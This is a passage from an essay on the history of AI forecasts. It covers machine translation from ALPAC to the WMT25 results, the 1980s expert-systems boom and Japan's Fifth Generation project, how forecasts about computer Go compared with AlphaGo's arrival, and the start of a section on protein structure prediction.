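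ALPAC's pessimism may also have been partly self-fulfilling, since a committee that advises funders can delay a technology by predicting that it won't arrive soon. It is hard to tell how much the funding cuts mattered, because the methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power and digital text than anyone had in 1966.

### Learning from text

Around 1990, researchers at IBM trained a translation program on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, instead of relying on rules written by linguists. The program estimated which words corresponded to each other and then looked for the most probable translation of a new sentence. Prószéky writes in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report* that large text collections of this kind transformed the field during the 1990s. In 2016 Google began moving its translation service to neural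 networks, which process a whole sentence at once and produce much more fluent translations.

Bar-Hillel thought the field overrated statistics and doubted that anyone could collect reliable word counts cheaply enough. But one of his warnings fits the newer systems well. He worried that when output reads smoothly and is about 95% correct, readers would have few clues to the errors, and he called this low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise".

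A 2018 dispute showed that a finding of human parity can depend on how the translations are judged. That March, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached parity with human translators on a standard set of Chinese news stories translated into English, meaning that raters' scores for the two showed no statistically significant difference. The raters had judged one sentence at a time. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare the same system's output with human translations. The professionals showed no significant preference when they judged how well single sentences conveyed the meaning, but they preferred the human translations when they judged whole documents. A person who sees only one sentence cannot detect some errors, such as a name translated in two different ways.

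The main annual comparison of machine translation systems now uses whole documents. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) covers tests of 60 systems, with people rating the output for 15 language pairs. The organisers deliberately chose difficult texts. The human translation was in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs, and the best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model. The titles of the yearly reports, listed in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), show how quickly the verdict changed. The 2023 title described language models as "here but not quite there yet", and the 2025 title was a call to stop testing on easy texts.

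That result comes close to refuting Bar-Hillel, because he defined high quality as the average work of a qualified translator. But Kocmi and colleagues found that leading systems still struggle with non-standard writing, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Ratings are also imprecise. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between human annotators is often low and varies widely between languages and types of text. Automatic scoring can be worse. In 2025 it ranked one system first for all but one language pair, but human raters placed that system well below the best.

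In the 1950s, Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that Bar-Hillel had given up hope of any machine producing an acceptable translation of a real work of literature. In the 2025 tests, literary texts were the easiest type to translate, but they had an advantage because the organisers selected the hardest available documents only for news, speech and social media. The English literary texts were two chapters of an amateur story, though the Japanese ones were by an established author, Yamamoto Shūgorō.

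It is less clear how well systems translate languages with little written text, since the systems have fewer examples to learn from. The 2025 tests included Maasai and Bhojpuri for the first time, and Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi would be added. A study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025) found that multilingual tests tend to overestimate how well language models handle such languages, because of which languages the tests include. High scores on the major languages are therefore weak evidence of how well systems translate most of the world's several thousand others.

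In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, more than a third of the translators who replied said they had already lost work because of generative AI. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower.

### Why both sides can use the case

How wrong Dostert was depends on what he meant by "important functional areas". If he meant rough translations that specialists could decipher, his forecast was only four to six years too early, since by 1963 Georgetown had installed working systems at an American nuclear laboratory and at a European one in Italy. If he meant translations of ordinary documents as readable as those in the demonstration, as most newspaper readers surely assumed, it was decades too early.

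Bar-Hillel said that high-quality automatic translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future, which was good advice for anyone deciding what to fund in the 1960s. But he also said that it was unattainable "altogether", which proved too pessimistic. Someone who looked at the history only up to 1966, or even 1990, would conclude that enthusiasts mistake a demonstration for a product. The history up to 2025 also shows that an expert with a careful argument can be wrong to call something impossible.

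The two sides also disagree about what the pen example shows. Sceptics can point out that Bar-Hillel had identified a real gap, which took half a century to close and which no amount of work on the 1954 method would have closed. Optimists can reply that nobody had to write the universal encyclopedia. Programs trained on enormous amounts of text picked up much of the necessary knowledge, including roughly what fits inside what, while learning to predict words. We can't tell from the history of translation whether today's systems have a comparable gap, or whether more training would close it.

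## Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project

Bar-Hillel had argued that machines could not translate well because they knew nothing about the world. During the 1970s many AI researchers came to think that intelligence in general depends on such knowledge, and some built expert systems, programs supplied with knowledge of one narrow subject. These programs set off a commercial boom in the 1980s. Analysts forecast an industry worth billions of dollars, and Japan's government started the ten-year Fifth Generation project, which was based on related ideas. By the early 1990s many of the companies in the industry had gone out of business, and people who doubt today's AI timelines cite the episode as another of the field's broken promises.

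### How an expert system works

An expert system has two parts. One is a set of if-then rules about a subject, and the other is an inference engine, a general program that applies the rules to the facts of a case. A small system for diagnosing cars might have three rules:

- If the starter turns slowly and the headlights are dim, the battery is low.
- If the battery is low and more than five years old, it is worn out.
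- If the battery is worn out, the driver should replace it.

Suppose a driver reports a slow starter, dim headlights and a six-year-old battery. In forward chaining, the program starts from these facts. The first rule applies, so the program adds "the battery is low" to its list of facts. This triggers the second rule and then the third, which gives the advice. In backward chaining, the program starts from a possible conclusion, such as a worn-out battery, finds the rules that would establish it, and asks the driver only for what those rules require.

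The inference engine contains nothing about cars, so people can reuse it with other rules. Stanford researchers did this with Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections. They took out the medical rules and kept the rest as an empty "shell" for other subjects, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

Filling a shell with rules was slow. A specialist called a knowledge engineer interviewed experts, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program gave a wrong answer, the engineer traced the rules behind it and asked the expert what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led much of this research, argued that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. But few people had the training to collect them. The market research firm INPUT, in *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990*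 (1985), warned that without enough knowledge engineers expert systems "may come to a grinding halt".

The programs were also brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. If the driver in the example had left the headlights on overnight, the battery might only need charging, but the program would still recommend a new one. A mechanic would think to ask about the lights. The knowledge engineer could add a rule for that, but there would always be another case, and each new rule could interact with the old ones. The Government of Canada (1985) advised using expert systems only where the solution "must never depend on common sense". Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that the programs could not learn, so people had to revise the rules whenever the world changed.

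### Boom and bust

The best-known success was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers could choose from tens of thousands of parts, and R1 worked out how to turn an order into a complete computer. It started with 480 rules and went into service in 1981. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes says that by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gave an estimate of $25 million, while Communications of the ACM attributed savings of over $40 million to R1 and a related system together.

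According to the same textbook, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and was saving about $10 million a year. That is roughly $100,000 a year for each system in use, so most were probably modest tools. The textbook also says the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but that total includes robots, vision systems and specialised hardware. The expert systems business was much smaller. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a trade newsletter's annual review, put the 1988 income of American companies selling tools for building expert systems at about $88 million, including consulting.

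The decline began around 1987. Several tool companies closed that year and the next. Makers of expensive workstations designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research, lost their customers to companies selling cheaper general-purpose machines. Symbolics, one of the workstation makers, had sold $69 million worth in its 1985 fiscal year, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). At the end of 1987 DARPA, the American military research agency, abandoned the self-driving vehicle that was the flagship of its Strategic Computing programme. Customers had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts, but found that maintaining the software required specialists who were also hard to find. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that many.

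People kept using the technology after the companies selling it got into financial trouble. The US Department of Commerce, in *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, estimated that 70–80% of Fortune 500 companies were using AI to some degree in the early 1990s. It found that AI vendors' revenues more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, but the business as a whole was unprofitable. Four publicly held vendors lost $106 million on revenues of $473 million over those six years. Senator notes that database companies built rule-processing into their own products, so some of the technology survived under other names.

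### Scoring the market forecasts

Several forecasts from the boom had a date and a number, so they can be compared with the Commerce Department's estimates for 1993.

| Forecast | Predicted | Nearest outcome in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| International Resource Development, 1983 | All AI revenue: $8 billion in ten years | $900 million worldwide |
| INPUT, 1985 | AI software and services: $885 million by 1990 | Just over $200 million in sales by North American vendors |
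| Government of Canada, 1985 | Expert systems worldwide: could top $1.2 billion within five years | $350 million in North America |
| INPUT, on Europe | AI market: $800 million by 1991 | $300 million for everywhere outside North America |

The first forecast appeared in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, and Laws (1983) copied it to an online discussion group under the title *IRD Report*. International Resource Development put AI revenue at $70 million in 1983, so its forecast implied growth of about 61% a year for a decade. Revenue actually grew about 29% a year, to $900 million. That is fast for most industries, but the forecast was still almost nine times too high. The firm also expected widespread medical use in about five years. Ten years later, the Commerce Department did not list medicine among the main commercial uses.

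The other comparisons are rougher. INPUT counted consulting, which the vendor sales may partly leave out. On the most generous comparison, which counts worldwide spending of every kind, the market reached INPUT's figure about three years late. INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence European Market Opportunities* was further off. Two years after its deadline, the whole world outside North America was still spending well under half of what the report had forecast for Europe. The Canadian figure was given only as a possibility ("could top"). If expert systems had the same share of the AI market everywhere, worldwide spending on them in 1993 was about $525 million, less than half the Canadian figure.

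All four forecasts were too fast, but they are not independent evidence, because the forecasters were extrapolating from the same boom. Some forecasters also had a reason to be optimistic. International Resource Development charged $1,650 for its report, and a company is more likely to pay that much for a report on a market that is about to grow rapidly.

Forecasts for a single year could also be too high. Cutter Information Corp. projected that in 1989 American vendors would sell 7,000 mid-priced tools, 400 mainframe tools and 1,100 tools written in Lisp. It later estimated sales of about 4,500, 237 and 970. Yet when it graded its eleven general predictions for the year, it marked eight as right and one as mostly right. One of the eight was that the market would "grow slowly", which is much easier to get right than a sales figure.

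The newsletter then announced that "the AI winter is over" and predicted a good 1990, with 1991 and 1992 even better. The vendors that the Commerce Department surveyed made a profit in 1990 but lost money in 1991 and 1992. The department blamed much of their losses on the collapse of the mainframe business, which the newsletter had picked as the winning part of the market.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

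Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981 and launched it in 1982. Its researchers planned to build computers around logical inference, with many processors applying rules to stored knowledge at the same time. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

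The technical goals are the easiest to assess. Gaines reported in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that the first machine was meant to perform 30,000 logical inferences a second, and a later parallel machine a billion. The project's researchers built working parallel machines that reached about 150 million, which was within the planned range but well below the top.

The project did much worse on its broader goals. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had written about the project at its start, recalled describing its ultimate goal as systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade". The researchers built applications only as demonstrations, and the machines never became commercial products. Gaines had listed speech, natural language and vision among the ways the project intended to make computers usable by anyone, but the work concentrated on hardware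 and programming languages.

Reviewers could therefore reach opposite verdicts by judging the project against different goals. Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) called it an "outstanding success", chiefly because it had shown that logic could serve as a single framework for designing machines and software. Bibel was hardly neutral, since he had been in contact with the project's leaders since 1979 and shared their enthusiasm for logic. But he was right that the project achieved much of its technical plan. The larger mistake was expecting computer users to want fast inference machines.

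### Whether the field promised human-level AI

Muehlhauser found that the excitement about AI in the 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial programs, although AI researchers of the time are often said to have promised machines as intelligent as people and failed to deliver. He knew of only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 that gave a date for human-level AI, and these extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

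The business press was also more careful than its headlines suggested. A 1982 *Fortune* article quoted by Muehlhauser opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work, and it ended with a warning about exaggeration. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, feared that a fad would create "romantic expectations" and then disappointment, as had happened before. In 1984 the same journalist reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, thought the new systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. According to the article, expert systems would outperform human experts only in a few very specialised applications.

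However, Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired the Fifth Generation project's main committee, wrote that in its systems "intelligence will be greatly improved to match that of a human being". Since the project had a ten-year plan, this could be read as a forecast of human-level AI by about 1992. But the rest of the sentence is about how people would communicate with computers, and Gaines quotes it in an argument about ease of use, so Moto-oka may have meant something much more modest.

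Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck did more than anyone to make the project famous in the West. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, they presented it as a major economic threat to the United States. Feigenbaum called for a national plan, "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". The hype was mainly about industrial leadership and the value of expert knowledge.

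The most general project was Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the mid-1980s to write down everyday knowledge as rules and facts. It was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. Lenat estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program would have enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. The project continued for decades and accumulated 30 million rules without reaching that point. Some people aimed well beyond narrow programs, but companies were mostly buying software to configure computers and find faults in equipment.

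### The warning of 1984

The phrase "AI winter" became public at the height of the boom, at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the panel discussion. Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired it, described a worst case in which, within five years, DARPA's vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, every start-up would collapse and nobody could get money for AI. He said that "some" already called this an AI winter, by analogy with nuclear winter. He thought neither this scenario nor a milder version was very likely.

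Schank was gloomier, and expected large companies to set up AI groups with barely trained staff, get poor results and complain to the government. He also admitted to making a bad forecast. When a colleague told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, he had replied that he could do it all in ten years, but he now thought it might take more than fifty.

Two other panellists were more hopeful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shake-out among the companies selling AI machines and expert systems, but expected government funding to hold up. John McDermott, R1's designer, thought disappointed customers would become better informed rather than turn away from AI. When an audience member said they could see no successful system except R1, McDermott named several others but could not say how much their owners used them.

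By the end of the decade, DARPA had given up on its vehicle and many start-ups had failed, but the US government was still spending about $150 million a year on AI research, and Japan's project ran until 1993. Communications of the ACM therefore overstates the decline when it says the worst case was taking place "just as described". Events were closer to the milder version, which Drew McDermott had also thought unlikely. Ohlander was right about the shake-out but too confident about funding, since DARPA scaled back Strategic Computing.

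### What kind of evidence this is

This case is good evidence that people selling or studying a fast-growing AI market can badly overestimate its size. It is poor evidence about timelines for human-level AI, because very few people gave one, and most of those who did weren't selling expert systems. It also doesn't show that researchers as a group were too optimistic, since some of the best-known ones were warning about exaggeration while the money was still coming in.

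The episode is more useful as a warning about investment, and Senator applies that warning to the present boom in language models. Companies and governments put large sums into one method before they knew how well it would work outside the tasks where it had first succeeded. DARPA assumed that existing techniques would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. Computers did become faster, but that did not make rules easier to collect or programs less brittle.

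Even that warning needs to be checked against booms that succeeded. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also started as a disputed idea in research laboratories and reached customers through start-ups with close ties to universities. They became standard in business, and Oracle, which sold them, grew into one of the world's largest software firms. An investor in the early 1980s who knew only that expert systems were a new method with impressive prototypes could have grouped them with relational databases. To tell the two apart, the investor would have had to ask how much expert labour each new customer would need, and how much more it would take to maintain the system.

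## Computer Go

The strongest Go programs of the 1990s worked much like expert systems. Programmers wrote in what good players know, but the programs still played badly. In 2016 a program that had learned from human games and from playing against itself beat one of the best players in the world. Some experts had expected this to take decades longer, but others had predicted the date nearly correctly.

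### Why the chess method failed

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones by enclosing them. Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained why Deep Blue's approach would not work in Go. A chess program lists the legal moves, the replies to each move and the replies to those, and then scores the positions it reaches. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, and a Go player has about 200. Looking four moves ahead therefore involves about 1.5 million possibilities in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. A Go computer as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to look fourteen moves ahead, even if it ignored most of the possibilities.

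Scoring a position was harder still. A chess program can add up the pieces, counting a pawn as one and a queen as nine, to estimate roughly who is winning. In Go all stones are alike, and a stone is worth something only if the opponent can't capture the group it belongs to. Whether the group can be captured may depend on a single stone. Strong players sense this from experience. David Fotland, who wrote one of the best programs of the time, tried to reproduce that sense by hand-coding some 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas such as "attack a weak group". In 1998 very strong players could beat programs that had a head start of 25 to 30 stones, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*.

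I. J. Good predicted dates for human-level AI that were far too early, but he judged the difficulty of computer Go well. In a 1965 passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, he expected Go to be even harder to program than chess because its principles are "more qualitative and mysterious". He wrote that a programmer would have to either put those principles into exact rules or design a program that learns.

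### Random games and neural networks

The first big improvement came around 2006, when programmers stopped scoring positions and began using Monte Carlo tree search, which Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explain in *Go-bot, go*. From the current position, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many thousands of times. If it wins 73% of the random games that start with move A and only 54% of those that start with move B, A is probably better. The program keeps a tally for each move and spends more of its games on the moves that have done well, while still testing some it has rarely tried. At the end it plays the move with the most wins, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games are more reliable evidence than 7 wins in 10.

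Programs improved quickly. In 2009 Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, beat a world-class professional on a small 9-by-9 board. In March 2013 Crazy Stone, written by the French programmer Rémi Coulom, beat a former Japanese champion on the full board with a head start of four stones.

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how one network learned to suggest moves by training on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best result from any other group. The researchers then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to win more often.

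Another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position, a judgement that Fotland and others had been unable to write down. At first it memorised results, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner. The researchers fixed this by generating 30 million new self-play games and training it on one position from each.

During a game, AlphaGo explored moves that had scored well so far, with a bonus for those the first network rated highly. The bonus shrank each time the program tried the move. To score a new position, it combined the second network's estimate, v, with the result of one quick simulated game, z, using the formula (1 − λ)v + λz. The program played best with λ at 0.5, which weights the two equally. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

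In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and in March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* notes that AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017.

### Forecasts that were too slow

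The most quoted forecast is from the 1997 New York Times article, in which Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and fan of the game, said "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" and added that it might take even longer. By 2014 people were already recalling the remark as a mistake. *Notch one more for computers* cited it alongside Crazy Stone's win and attributed it to the article, without mentioning Hut.

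Specialists were pessimistic too. In 2001 Jonathan Schaeffer, who later worked on the Go program Fuego, wrote that programs of world-championship calibre would take "many decades of research and development".

A vote in June 2012 is sometimes cited as a forecasting failure by the best minds in computing. It took place at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, which about 33 Turing Award winners were due to attend. During a panel discussion, someone asked Ken Thompson, the inventor of Unix and a pioneer of computer chess, when computers would win at Go. Thompson recalled a computer chess championship around 1980 where everyone except him had been too optimistic about when a machine would beat the world champion. His own guess, 2011, was 14 years too late. The questioner then asked for a show of hands, starting at ninety years and going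 down in steps of ten. A fair number of people chose ten years. When he asked who expected it in less than ten, one man stood up, and the others laughed.

The man was right, but the vote is poor evidence of what Turing Award winners believed. The whole audience could vote, many people never raised a hand, and nobody counted the hands that went up. It was also unclear whether "fifty years" meant about fifty years or at most fifty. Someone who expected a win in eight years could have raised a hand at "ten" and then not voted on the last question. Thompson had also just warned everyone against optimism.

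Coulom was much better placed to judge. For a 2014 *Wired* article, Alan Levinovitz asked him when a machine would beat a professional without a head start. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui about a year and a half later.

David Levy had been very accurate about chess but was further off about Go. He kept to his date of about 2035 until AlphaGo's first win, then admitted he had been wrong. He explained in HuffPost UK that strong players often cannot say why one move is better than another, so he did not see how programmers could get that knowledge out of them and into a program. That was a good argument against writing the knowledge down by hand, but AlphaGo learned it from games, much as translation programs had learned about the world from text.

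### Forecasts that were nearly right

In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, wrote that a world-champion-level Go machine could be built within ten years. AlphaGo reached that level a year before his deadline. But Hsu was wrong about the method. He expected brute force to win again, using a machine that would search more than 100 trillion positions a second.

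In 2014 Levinovitz mentioned Hsu's forecast to show that Coulom was wise to be cautious, since Hsu had said much the same thing seven years earlier. Hsu's forecast still had three years to run, and it came true. A reader in 2014 could easily have concluded that Go was always ten years away, but that would have meant counting a censored forecast, one whose deadline had not yet passed, as a miss.

Several other examples come from Miles Brundage, who studied the pace of AI progress and wrote about AlphaGo between its 2015 and 2016 matches. His *Blog Posts* reports that in 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from past improvement and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years. In January 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Brundage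 and others had also written on Twitter that Coulom was too pessimistic. Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games, recalled that specialists at a meeting a year or so earlier generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress with a concerted effort.

Some of this evidence is weak. Brundage reported Bowling's answer and Champandard's recollection after AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was public, when the pessimists' private remarks were less likely to come up. The specialists at the meeting also gave no date.

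A 2012 book on reinforcement learning, the method of learning by trial and reward, is sometimes credited with foreseeing AlphaGo, but it only identified what Go programs lacked and did not predict that anyone would soon supply it. Its chapter about the future pointed out that nobody could get a program to judge Go positions accurately, and expressed hope for new methods that would learn to do so and still run fast. The same passage said that reinforcement learning could hardly be used well for Go. DeepMind built a method of the kind the book described within about four years.

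The dated forecasts can be scored against March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee:

| Made in | Forecaster | Expected date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | 2097 or later | At least 81 years too slow |
| 2007 | Hsu | By 2017 | Right |
| 2011 | Yamashita | 2015 | About a year too fast |
| 2014 | Coulom | About 2024 | About eight years too slow |
| 2015 | Bowling | By 2020 | Right |
| Before 2016 | Levy | About 2035 | About 19 years too slow |

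The large errors are all in one direction, but these are the forecasts that people happened to remember or look up. Brundage knew of no rigorous effort to ask experts about the future of computer Go, so nobody can say what a typical expert thought.

### How far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend

Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, the free moves a weaker player gets at the start. Programs had been gaining about one stone a year. In mid-2012 a leading program, Zen, held a rank of 5 dan on the internet server KGS, which made it a strong amateur, and the best professionals were less than five stones stronger. Extending the trend would have had programs matching the best professionals in about 2017.

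Extrapolating from the handicap matches gives a similar result. Programs needed a handicap of 25 to 30 stones in 1998 and four in 2013, a gain of 1.4 to 1.7 stones a year. At that rate they would have made up the last four stones between mid-2015 and early 2016. The close fit is partly luck, because the estimate relies on only two data points and progress came in bursts. Fotland has also warned that the early data are poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments.

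In the summer of 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that progress had been slower over the past few years, although they still believed programs would eventually match the best players. Signs of faster progress appeared within months. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a neural network that chose moves without any search and beat GNU Go, a traditional program, in 86% of games. Their paper appeared in December 2014, after Coulom's interview. By January 2016, an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly by adding neural networks, and a program by one or two researchers at Facebook had gained two or three ranks in a few months.

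Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. The results in DeepMind's paper allow a rough check. AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap and still won 77% of the games, about the win rate expected of a player one amateur rank stronger. That puts AlphaGo roughly five stones ahead of Crazy Stone, or about five years of progress at the old rate. DeepMind's tests left out the newest programs, and AlphaGo's lead over those was smaller.

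Brundage argued that much of this jump came from hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program. The smallest version used one GPU and was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. The additional hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional strength. He also thought people should account for the effort involved, since DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, including some of the best researchers in the field.

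But the comparison with the smallest version understates what the new methods achieved. DeepMind gave that version two seconds a move and gave Crazy Stone and Zen five. Extra hardware also helped less as the program grew. The version that played Fan Hui had more than twenty times the hardware of the single-machine version, yet it won only 77% of the games between the two, an advantage of about one amateur rank. The single-machine version had already won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

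The clearest evidence for the methods is that the first network, after training by self-play and without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated 100,000 games for every move. The best earlier network of this kind had won 11%.

Brundage also wondered how much AlphaGo owed to its large collection of human games. DeepMind soon answered that by building AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and became stronger than AlphaGo without learning from any human games.

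### When a rich laboratory takes an interest

Coulom and Levy both knew a great deal about game programs, but they did not foresee who would work on Go next. For years, most progress had come from individuals and small university groups. Levy wrote that he had failed to anticipate that Hassabis, whose company Google had bought for £400 million, would decide to take up the game.

A forecast based on past progress assumes that roughly the same number of people will keep working with roughly the same resources. Suppose that in 2014 a Go programmer thought programs had a 20% chance of beating a top professional within five years if nothing changed, and an 80% chance if a rich laboratory joined in. If he thought there was a 30% chance of one joining, his overall forecast should have been 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80%, or 38%. If he had ignored that possibility, his forecast would have been 20%, about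 half as high.

Knowing about Go helps with the 20% but hardly at all with the 30%, which depends on what a technology company wants to spend money on. The two are connected because a laboratory is more likely to take up a problem once it looks solvable. Brundage suggested that better hardware might only recently have made the AlphaGo project worth trying. Effort is therefore most likely to jump when a goal already seems about ten years away, which is also when specialists tend to extend the old trend.

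Brundage (2015), in *Modeling progress in AI*, had already called for forecasts that treat hardware, algorithms and human effort separately. Nobody seems to have published such a forecast for Go, which might have been ten years with small teams and three with a large one.

This explanation limits what the case can show about human-level AI. Go was a neglected problem that suddenly received a lot of money and talent. DeepMind and its rivals are already trying to build human-level AI, so a forecaster who assumes constant effort is less likely to miss a change in effort as large as the one in Go. Spending could still rise or fall a lot, and forecasts should allow for both.

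### Was it a decade early?

Hassabis wrote in March 2026 that AlphaGo came "a decade before many experts thought possible". DeepMind had made this claim in similar words from the start. Its 2016 paper says that people had believed the feat was at least a decade away, and it cites three works. Two are surveys of computer games published in 2000 and 2002, too old to show what experts thought in 2015. The third is Levinovitz's article, which quotes Coulom's estimate of "maybe ten years".

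Later accounts turned that remark, one programmer's reluctant guess, into a minimum that experts agreed on. Big Think's summary of the *Wired* article said that "experts predict" computer dominance in Go was "at least 10 years out". Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) likewise said that experts had predicted at least another ten years.

Hassabis's sentence is still partly fair. The win surprised knowledgeable people, and Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". Levy had expected it nearly two decades later. But "many experts" suggests a consensus that nobody measured, and Coulom never said an earlier win was impossible. It would be more accurate to say that AlphaGo won about eight years earlier than one leading Go programmer predicted, and about when a few other specialists expected.

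In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000 games, while AlphaGo's second network learned from 30 million. A late date for that task is therefore not evidence that AlphaGo surprised the researcher who gave it.

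People also misjudged what the milestone would mean, as they had with chess. The New York Times wrote in 1997 that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. The program that eventually won could only play Go. Brundage described the victory as progress towards general methods for building narrow systems, and thought that general systems were a separate problem. Hassabis now argues that AlphaGo's techniques for search and planning will be critical for AGI, but that claim is about later research and does not follow from the date of the match.

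Moving every AI forecast earlier because of Go would have led to new mistakes. Brundage, who had rightly thought Coulom too pessimistic, published probabilistic forecasts for 2017. He gave a 90% chance that no person would beat AlphaGo that year, and none did. But he also gave a 70% chance to superhuman play at *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that was very hard for AI systems, and 60% to speech recognition being essentially solved. Neither happened by the end of the year. Overall, he did only slightly better than he would have by answering 50% every time. He attributed some of the errors to relying on a few optimistic experts.

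## Protein structure prediction

In November 2020, AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's next famous program after AlphaGo, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments can measure them, a goal biologists had pursued for fifty years. Hardly anyone had written down a date for this beforehand, and the clearest forecast on record put it only two years too late. People still cite the result, alongside Go, as evidence that experts underestimate AI.

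### The problem and the test

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from a gene, but measuring the shape can take months or years of laboratory work. Structure prediction means computing the shape from the sequence.

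Since 1994 researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' report on the 2020 round, describes the procedure. The organisers look for proteins whose structures laboratories have just measured, or are about to measure, but have not made public. They send out the sequences, and teams normally have three weeks to return their predictions, which independent assessors compare with the measured structures. Because the structures are unpublished, teams cannot fit their programs to them. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the targets are also harder on average than a recently measured protein picked at random.

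The main score, called GDT, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and check the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. As *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains, they calculate the percentage of these atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place, then average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom. If the percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 98, the score is 77. Random models score about 20, and a score of 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. Above 90, the details are right as well, and the remaining differences may be errors in the experiment.

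### From a flat line to 92

According to AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, scores on the hardest targets, which are proteins with no detectable resemblance to any known structure, barely rose for roughly ten years before 2012. Scores began to climb when researchers learned to use evolutionary evidence. If a mutation changes one amino acid, a change in a neighbouring one often compensates for it, so two positions that vary together across related proteins are probably close together in the folded shape. By 2016 the best score on the hardest targets was about 40.

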